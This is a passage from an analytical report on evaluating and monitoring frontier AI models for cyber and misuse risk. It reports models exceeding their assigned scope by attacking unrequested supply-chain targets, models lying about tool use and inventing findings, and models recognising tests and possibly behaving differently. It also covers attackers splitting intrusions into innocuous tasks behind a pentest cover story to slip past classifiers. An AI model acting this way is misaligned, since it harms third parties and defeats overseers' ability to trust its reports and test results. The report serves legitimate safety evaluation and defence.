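That reduces the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed from 41% to 8.5%, but a persistent user could still get through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. It is therefore important to notice failed attempts. OpenAI monitors high-risk accounts across conversations and makes the model refuse more of their requests.

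Another outside evaluator, the security company Irregular, also found a large advance. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. The difficulty labels can't be very exact, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so even a Critical model failed at some tasks that a skilled attacker might attempt.

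### Attacks that nobody requested

The Critical level concerns what a model can do when someone directs it, but two findings in September were about things the models did without being asked.

UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on, so it can reach victims the attacker never targeted directly.

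The difference is probably not just chance. If each model had 48 runs, for example, those percentages would mean 14 runs and 3, and two models with the same propensity and capability would rarely differ by so much. But the figures cover completed attacks, which depend on both propensity and capability. GPT-5.6 Sol might have tried as often as Astra and failed more. To find out whether Astra is more inclined to exceed its instructions, testers would have to compare how often each model began such an attack.

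Either way, the result seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better at respecting the boundaries of a task, a contrast Gooding draws in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But a model could get better at this in ordinary use and still do worse in a hacking test, where its instructions encourage it to attack something.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, despite its Critical level of ability, because it believed it could stop customers from misusing the model. But filters on customers' requests are much less useful if the customer asks for something harmless and the model exceeds the request on its own.

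Developers have strong reasons to avoid such a delay, so the decision suggests that OpenAI took the result seriously. The decision is also harder for outsiders to check than a capability threshold. A claim that a model "reliably" keeps to its task means little without the number of runs, the kind of temptation in each, and the highest failure rate the company would accept.

### The terms for GPT-6.2 Astra

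OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in the middle of November. Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers could use both, as could developers. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* reports that both models are at the Critical level for hacking and the High level for biology and chemistry. OpenAI restricts certain high-risk hacking requests and supports approved defensive research through Daybreak. It also strengthened its monitoring for unauthorised actions by the models, the problem that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

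GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model at the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

In April, Anthropic limited who could use its best hacking model. By November, OpenAI was selling a stronger one to the public and limiting which requests it would answer. According to prices in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and InfoCity, GPT-6.2 Sol costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra, which was the only Critical model about ten weeks earlier. Broad access helps far more defenders, but it means OpenAI relies mostly on filters and monitoring to keep attackers from benefiting too.

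### Zero Energy

On 1 December UK AISI published results from a much harder range, "Zero Energy". It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has a network in three separate parts, a dedicated computer for administration and automatic protection on individual machines. The goal was to obtain a scrambled form of the research network's main administrator password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped to build the range and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, helped to review the design.

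The range's builders planted no route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's review found no complete route either. A model couldn't succeed just by recognising a standard exercise. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had spent five months on the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

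GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A fault in the test equipment had cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI's lower prices explain part of the drop in cost, but not the shorter run time.

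Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74%, and eleven in eleven imply at least about 72%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower the second figure to 62%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten of its runs, so its true success rate could be as high as 31%. That is still well below either lower bound, so the difference between the generations is real on this network.

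Ability may not have risen as abruptly as the scores. When Irregular ran another set of attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy has a single goal that a model either reaches or doesn't, so it can't show a near miss. A developer that relied only on a test like this for warning would have seen no success from one model and complete success from the next. Two models now solve Zero Energy every time, so it can distinguish them only by speed and cost.

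In these runs, UK AISI saw the models form hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that this behaviour supports OpenAI's placement of both models at the Critical level. The behaviour fits the part of the definition about working without human direction, but it supports the part about real, well-protected systems less strongly because of the test conditions.

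### Which way the caveats point

The institute describes its results as a minimum. But several conditions made the attack easier than a real one, so the results are a minimum only for performance on this range, not for the danger outside it.

| Condition on Zero Energy | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| No security staff, and no response to alerts | Easier |
| A router error let the models reach internal servers from the start | Easier |
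| One important Windows protection was off, and the latest updates were missing | Easier |
| No neglected old systems | Probably harder |
| No human guiding the model | Harder |
| No cloud services or real users | Unclear |

The router error is the most serious of these. UK AISI had meant the models to start outside the company and break in, but the error let them reach internal systems immediately, though without any passwords. All 23 completed runs by the two models had this advantage, so the test provides no evidence about how well they could have broken in. The next version will test models starting from both outside and inside the company.

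The lack of security staff makes the times hard to interpret. At a hypothetical company, staff notice an intruder after 24 hours on average, with the same chance in every hour. The chance that an attack lasting T hours finishes before they notice is exp(−T/24). The table compares this company with one whose staff take four hours on average.

| Length of attack | Average detection time 24 hours | Average detection time 4 hours |
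|---|---|---|
| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra, median) | 17% | Almost 0% |
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra, median) | 53% | 2% |
| 5.3 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest) | 80% | 27% |

The gain in speed between the two models would matter a great deal against the slower company, even though both scored 100% on the range. A typical attack by either model would nearly always fail against the faster company. A model that had to avoid attention might work more slowly or learn to be much harder to notice, but tests on this range can't show which, because alarms there have no consequences.

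### The warning to organisations

The NCSC published a warning on the same day. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks on their own. He also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He said they should disconnect systems from the internet if they don't need it, and fix flaws in the rest within hours of learning of them. He also advised them to monitor for intruders, replace equipment they can no longer update, protect administrators' accounts and practise recovering from an attack. In remarks quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, he acknowledged that none of this advice was new, only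 more urgent.

Sceptics can find good evidence in the NCSC's annual review, which was published at the start of November and covers 337 incidents. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, most successful attacks still used familiar weaknesses, and none of the AI use the centre had observed enabled a new class of attack. British organisations had also received a government letter in April and another warning with the review. Each further warning based on a simulation could make the next one easier to ignore, especially when headlines mention the five hours and omit the router.

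The argument for warning early is stronger here. Attackers mostly use familiar weaknesses, so the recommended precautions are worthwhile even if UK AISI has overestimated the models. The main exception is the demand for repairs within hours, since hurried updates can break working systems. Haigh sensibly concentrates this demand on machines exposed to the internet. Waiting for proof from real attacks would also mean warning people only after some had been harmed. An AI-assisted attack had disabled online services at the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, but the government had not said who was responsible, so the incident couldn't be used to judge how much the newest models help attackers.

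UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published this early warning 18 days later, about two weeks after OpenAI put the model on sale. The Prime Minister saw the findings shortly before the public did, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the version sold to customers had tighter safeguards and required extra vetting for wider access.

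That reply applies only to models that OpenAI controls. Haigh estimated that models with published weights, whose safeguards users can remove, would catch up in four to six months. Counting from the release of GPT-6 Astra, a comparable open model would arrive between early January and early March 2027. Organisations that started preparing only when the December warning came would have one to three months before then.

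## From a test sample to millions of users: forecasting rare outputs

Twelve runs on Zero Energy were informative because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all of them. A small sample is much less informative about a rare output, such as usable instructions for a poison from a model that refuses nearly every such request. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 queries and get no harmful output. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. The testers can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a million similar queries would produce about 3,000 harmful outputs.

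The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate after n queries without a failure. To rule out a rate of one in a million, testers would need about three million such queries. The limit holds only if the test queries are a random sample of what people will ask.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to learn more from the same 1,000 queries. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, measure each query's chance of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. These probabilities distinguish a query with a 1 in 5,000 chance from one with a 1 in a billion chance, even when neither produces a harmful answer in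 the test.

Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method concentrates on those. It first converts each probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries. It then takes the ten highest scores in the sample, works out what share of all queries score at least that high, and fits a straight line:

ln(share) = a × s + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Among n queries, the riskiest should be roughly the one that only a share of 1/n can match. Putting 1/n into the line gives its score, and reversing the conversion gives its probability:

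s(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−s(n)))

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximum values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many random values approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale. They support this choice partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve during training, so the assumption is reasonable but still needs testing against data.

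Here is an example with invented numbers. In a sample of 1,000 queries, the fitted line (a = −8.0, b = −22.4) gives the 1-in-100 query a 0.01% chance of producing the harmful output and the 1-in-1,000 query a 0.1% chance. −ln p shrinks by a quarter between those two points, and by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest | Chance that it produces the harmful output |
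|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

If the testers tried each of their ten riskiest queries once, they would have about a 0.3% chance of seeing a harmful output. Among 100,000 queries, the riskiest 1% would together have about a 40% chance of producing at least one harmful output, even though the riskiest single query would have only a 2.1% chance, based on the line.

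### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, a Claude model that rarely refuses wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological dangers. Jones and colleagues sent these to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the unfinished "base" versions of both. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. To save computing time, they measured the probability that a model would output one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, rather than the probability of every possible harmful answer.

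The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the tenfold range must typically have been far outside it. The average absolute error was below two percentage points, so most of these misses probably involved probabilities too small to matter much.

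A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. The tail method's lower rate matters because a developer that underestimates the risk may release a model it should have held back.

The researchers also ran a smaller but more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether the answers contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, but they extended to 10,000 queries at most.

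In another experiment, which dealt with harmless users, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those that turn a model into a medical or sales assistant. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Developers most need a forecast when none of the test instructions has led the model to prefer the bad option, and in those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively.

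The method can fail because a line fitted to ten data points is noisy, or because the sample is too small to contain any of the extreme queries that determine the true slope. The experiments covered increases of at most a thousandfold, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion requires the line to stay straight over a millionfold increase. The forecast also depends on future queries resembling the test queries, but attackers change theirs when they find something that works.

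In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address the reliance on one fixed sentence. They asked five small open-weight models the same 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once with its most likely words, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

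Sampling ten thousand answers per question takes too much compute for routine testing. Angell and colleagues therefore alter the model so that harmful answers become common, sample from the altered version, and then weight each answer by how likely the original was to give it. This produced similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which most outside testers don't have.

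They also found that ordinary rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% when they phrased it differently. A test set with only one wording of each request could easily miss the dangerous wording, and fitting a curve to that set's results would not reveal it.

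Outsiders can estimate the probability of rare outputs in stages, without access to a model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this for extremely long or repetitive answers in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They find the prompts that produce the longest answers, search near those for prompts that produce even longer ones, and multiply the probabilities of the stages. As few as 200 queries can be enough. But the prompts are artificial, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

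### Models that recognise a test

All these forecasts also depend on the model behaving the same way in tests and in use. A model with evaluation awareness can tell when it is being tested, and the forecasts may be wrong if it then behaves differently. The problem is most serious for scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. A model that did this would have a reason to behave well in front of testers. Models can also underperform in tests on purpose.

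*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between two measurements. Testers can count how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test. They can also test whether the model can tell tests from real use by showing it a record of a conversation and asking which it came from.

In 2025, models already commonly showed awareness of being tested without being asked about it. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned about how it would be graded in 48% of samples and showed awareness of an alignment test in 14%. Apollo Research therefore couldn't rule out that the model behaved better in these tests than it would elsewhere. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that such awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. They add that OpenAI's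 o3 began reasoning about how to satisfy the graders during training that was meant only to improve its capabilities.

Li and colleagues measured the second kind for 12 models, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

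A model that never mentions a test may still recognise one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that test prompts and real prompts produce distinguishable internal patterns in all six open-weight models it examined. *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that its model mentioned being tested at similar rates in safety tests and in real traffic, except in the jailbreak tests. The report rightly doesn't treat a model's failure to mention a test as proof that it was unaware of one.

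It is less clear how much awareness changes behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which strengthening or suppressing a model's internal signal for "this is a test" changed its safety-related behaviour. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%, and another which found that spoken awareness had limited effect.

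These findings suggest that most current test results have some value, but they are less reassuring about rare outputs. A gap of half a percentage point would look negligible in a study of 25 models, but it would mean 5,000 extra harmful answers in a million relevant requests.

Making tests more realistic also has limits. The UK AISI case study points out that there are some dangerous situations in which nobody would yet use a model, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test however convincing the details are.

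### Replaying real conversations

One remedy is to test models on real queries instead of invented ones. OpenAI already builds some tests from production traffic, meaning conversations with its released models, but it picks cases where those models did badly. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI warns that the error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic. Changes in these error rates can also be a poor guide to changes in real use. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on the hard prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero, while the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 answers.

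*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's newer method. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next answer. An automatic audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counts the known kinds, such as lying about tool results or giving disallowed sexual content. After release, the researchers repeat the count on real traffic and compare it with the forecast.

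They applied this to three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with 20 categories each. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a blog post on the same work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Among the comparable categories whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the hard prompts. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 answers.

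| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the last row, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the live one, and estimate that with a perfect copy of the live set-up, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

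The blog post calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, but OpenAI revised them after registering a first set before release. It improved the method and registered new forecasts about six weeks later, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The first set did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It did better than the hard prompts, but the difference could have been chance (P = 0.13). The revised set beat the hard prompts more clearly but still didn't beat the assumption of no change.

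This result is less impressive than the headline figures suggest, partly because many rates barely changed between the two models, which made a forecast of "no change" hard to beat. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, the simulation was closer than "no change" eight times. The method is useful because developers worry most about large changes, but one prospective trial isn't enough to show how far to trust it.

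The evidence on awareness is stronger. In every group of traditional tests, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the records as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It reasoned about oversight in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests and in 0.12% of samples from real use.

That comparison used conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun, but a new model has to continue conversations begun by an older one. Li and colleagues found that the model that first wrote a conversation affects how much it looks like a test, even after the new model rewrites the last nine messages. They saw the main difference between companies, so the effect may be small when OpenAI replays its own traffic. In the GPT-5.4 forecast, which used an older model's conversations, the model mentioned being tested 2.7 times per 100,000 answers, close to the 2.2 later seen in use.

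Outsiders, who can't replay private conversations, can use public ones instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat estimates were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, so this is a weak check, but it doesn't require the developer's cooperation.

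### New tools, new users and very rare events

Replaying conversations is harder when the model can act. If an unreleased model could send real emails or change real files during the simulation, the test might cause the harm. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to imitate the tools' replies. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, using a judge model to compare real continuations with simulated ones. When the second model had no extra information, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the second model had the original session, the code, past tool replies and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

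Simulated tools can still hide the consequences of an action. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes a similar system for customer-service agents, lists delays, lasting changes to data and side effects as untested. These account for much of the danger from an agent that can alter other people's systems. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with a tool that its predecessor never had.

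The sample in OpenAI's study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and traffic from developers who connect their own software to the model. It covered only people who let OpenAI use their data, which a careful criminal probably would not do. A more capable model may also attract users who had no reason to try the old one.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure outputs that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The limit from the start of this section also applies, since 700,000 clean answers would still allow about 4,300 failures in a billion. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for this. A developer could also apply the tail method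 to real conversations, which would provide the representative queries that Jones and colleagues need, but it would still have to assume that the line holds far beyond the data.

Testing again after release accounts for new users and tools because it uses what people actually do, though some harm may have occurred by then. A single check, such as OpenAI's measurement of GPT-5.4 from the first to the third week after release, isn't enough, because rates of misbehaviour in OpenAI's earlier releases typically varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions, which is a reason to repeat the test after each such change.

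## Misuse found by monitoring: the espionage campaign GTG-1002

Developers monitor live use to find spies, who hide what they are doing and may account for only a few sessions among millions. Replaying old conversations is little help in finding them, though it helps predict how a new model will treat ordinary users. The best-known case found by monitoring is GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a group that used Claude to break into organisations in 2025.

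### From detection to publication

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesperson called this attribution "unfounded speculation" and that independent agencies had not confirmed it.

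The attackers built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The software divided each intrusion into small jobs for several copies of the model. Each job looked like routine technical work, and the attackers claimed to be a security company testing defences. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

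That percentage covers the running of the campaign and appears to leave out the work of building the software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the software and that this was the hardest part. He thought that without AI, the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people. That means much less labor for an intelligence service, but it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the same model.

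Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that these errors may explain why most of the intrusions failed.

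Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, later testified to Congress. The transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) is garbled at the key point, but he seems to have said that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. If so, some accounts could have stayed active for more than three weeks. The lead time, as defined in the first section, was zero.

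Anthropic published its findings on 13 November, about two months after noticing the activity. The next day it corrected its claim that the model had made thousands of requests per second, saying instead that the model had made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. On 26 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) announced the hearing at which Graham testified. Anthropic chose its own publication date, though some laws now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

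### How misuse monitoring works

Developers cannot read millions of conversations, so they start with automatic classifiers, like those Anthropic added for Claude Opus 4, which can block a message or flag it for review. A classifier that examines one message at a time is poorly suited to detecting a campaign like this one, because the attack is visible only in the pattern across many ordinary-looking tasks. Anthropic reported that the sustained nature of the activity eventually triggered detection, but did not specify the signal.

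The next step is to review whole accounts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised each account's activity and matched it to a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user appeared to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage.

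The score is the sum of its three parts. If they were multiplied, a zero for any part would make the whole score zero, so someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would seem harmless. The disadvantage of adding is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

GTG-1002 scored 100, the maximum, but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out because its software linked the techniques into a complete operation. A system that ranked accounts by the number of suspicious techniques would have missed this. But Anthropic designed the score after investigating the group, so the result doesn't show that the score would have caught it in September 2025.

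Human investigators decide what a suspicious account is doing. They can link accounts that share infrastructure, compare them with earlier attacks and contact possible victims. They also have to recognise professionals who attack networks with the owner's permission. Anthropic now automatically blocks some hacking requests on its most capable models, and has a programme that lets verified defenders continue work that attackers also do.

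Reading private conversations intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. A developer can reduce this intrusion by having a model group similar conversations, remove identifying details and describe only groups above a minimum size. Staff can then notice a new kind of misuse that no classifier was built to detect. But the minimum size that protects individuals can also hide a small spy group, so these summaries are better for following trends than for catching a particular one. Developers use related methods to monitor their own AI agents inside the company.

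### One real flag in a thousand

Serious misuse is so rare that even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer handles 10 million sessions, of which 10 are malicious. Its classifier detects 99% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

- malicious sessions flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- harmless sessions flagged: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

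Only about one flag in 1,000 identifies real misuse. Reviewing all the flags at ten minutes each would take one investigator about 42 working weeks.

A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's. The table assumes that the second check also detects 99% of the malicious sessions it reviews.

| Checks | Malicious sessions still flagged | Harmless sessions still flagged | Share of flags that are real |
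|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| With a second check that clears 99.9% of false alarms | 9.8 | 10 | 49% |
| With a second check that clears 90% of false alarms | 9.8 | 1,000 | 1% |

In the second row, the investigator has about 20 flags to read, which takes a little over three hours. The last row shows what might happen if the same thing triggers both checks, such as the name of a hacking tool that defenders also use. Both checks may also miss the same misuse if they read the same text, since a cover story about authorised testing that gets past the first may get past the second.

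Reviewing whole accounts provides some of the missing independence. Suppose the 10 malicious sessions come from one account, and the harmless ones come from about a million accounts with 10 sessions each. The developer investigates only accounts with at least three flags. If false alarms were independent, the chance that any harmless account would reach three flags would be about 12%. The attacker's account would almost certainly reach three, and would still have a 95% chance of doing so if the classifier had only a 50% chance of flagging each of its sessions.

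A professional tester may trigger the classifier every day, so repeated flags do not prove malice. An attacker can also spread ten sessions over ten accounts without reaching three flags on any of them. GTG-1002 used several accounts, so investigators had to keep banning accounts as the inquiry went on.

### What each party can see

Three kinds of information become available after a model's release: how people use it, how they integrate it into larger systems, and what harm results. Monitoring the model's use provides only the first.

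| Kind of information | Who usually holds it | In the case of GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Integration: the tools, data and software connected to the model | Customers and application makers, with part visible to the developer | The attackers, though Anthropic could reconstruct much of their set-up |
| Use: requests, answers and account activity | The developer, or whoever runs the model | Anthropic |
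| Harm: what someone stole, broke or disrupted | Victims, security companies, insurers and police | The targeted organisations |

Neither Anthropic nor the targeted companies could assess the danger alone. Anthropic had records of the intrusions the model reported, but these reports were sometimes false. A targeted company could check whether someone had entered its network, but probably couldn't tell that a model had carried out the intrusion. Notifying victims can therefore improve the developer's estimate of the harm, if the victims report what they find.

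### Had the earlier stages predicted it?

Anthropic has never said which version of Claude the group used. Anthropic's most capable public model at the time was Claude Opus 4.1, released the month before the company noticed the campaign. One of the hacking dangers considered in the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, "significant parallelization by elite actors", comes close to describing what happened.

The tests gave much less indication of how near the danger was. Anthropic had no formal capability threshold for hacking, and it ran only some of its hacking tests on Claude Opus 4.1 because it regarded the model as a small improvement. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 exercises at least once in 30 attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4, which gave little reason for alarm. None of the exercises involved a skilled operator supervising attacks on 30 organisations at once. There was also no trial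 with human participants and no new test by a government institute.

A more realistic test might not have given a clear warning either. No public model completed the simpler of UK AISI's two main simulated networks before April 2026, seven months after this campaign. But the attackers had people to approve steps and discard false results, and they didn't need to succeed everywhere. If each of 30 independent attempts had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 96%.

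Forecasts were right that AI would become more capable of cyberattacks. Anthropic's tests had suggested that hacking capabilities were doubling every six months. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reports that experts had put fully autonomous attacks 12 to 18 months away, and that the campaign shortened this timeline. The claim about the shortened timeline is slightly overstated, since Anthropic counted perhaps four to six critical human decisions in each intrusion campaign. The attack showed that partly autonomous attacks were already useful, which the experts' forecast didn't rule out.

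The most specific warning came from Anthropic's earlier monitoring report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025), which described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code. Espionage required more automation than that operation but no new kind of access to the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that most organisations don't systematically list the ways their systems could be misused. It also considers the methods for anticipating misuse immature, especially where a model's abilities depend on the tools around it. Anthropic had identified the right danger in its system card, but it had no test that combined the model with the tools and human supervision that these attackers used.

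### Too little evidence for defenders

Security researchers complained that the November report contained almost nothing they could use. Investigators normally publish "indicators of compromise", such as the addresses of an attacker's computers, so that other organisations can search their records for the same intruder. Anthropic published none, and Murray points out that defenders therefore couldn't tell whether they too had been victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the techniques were standard ones that existing products could detect.

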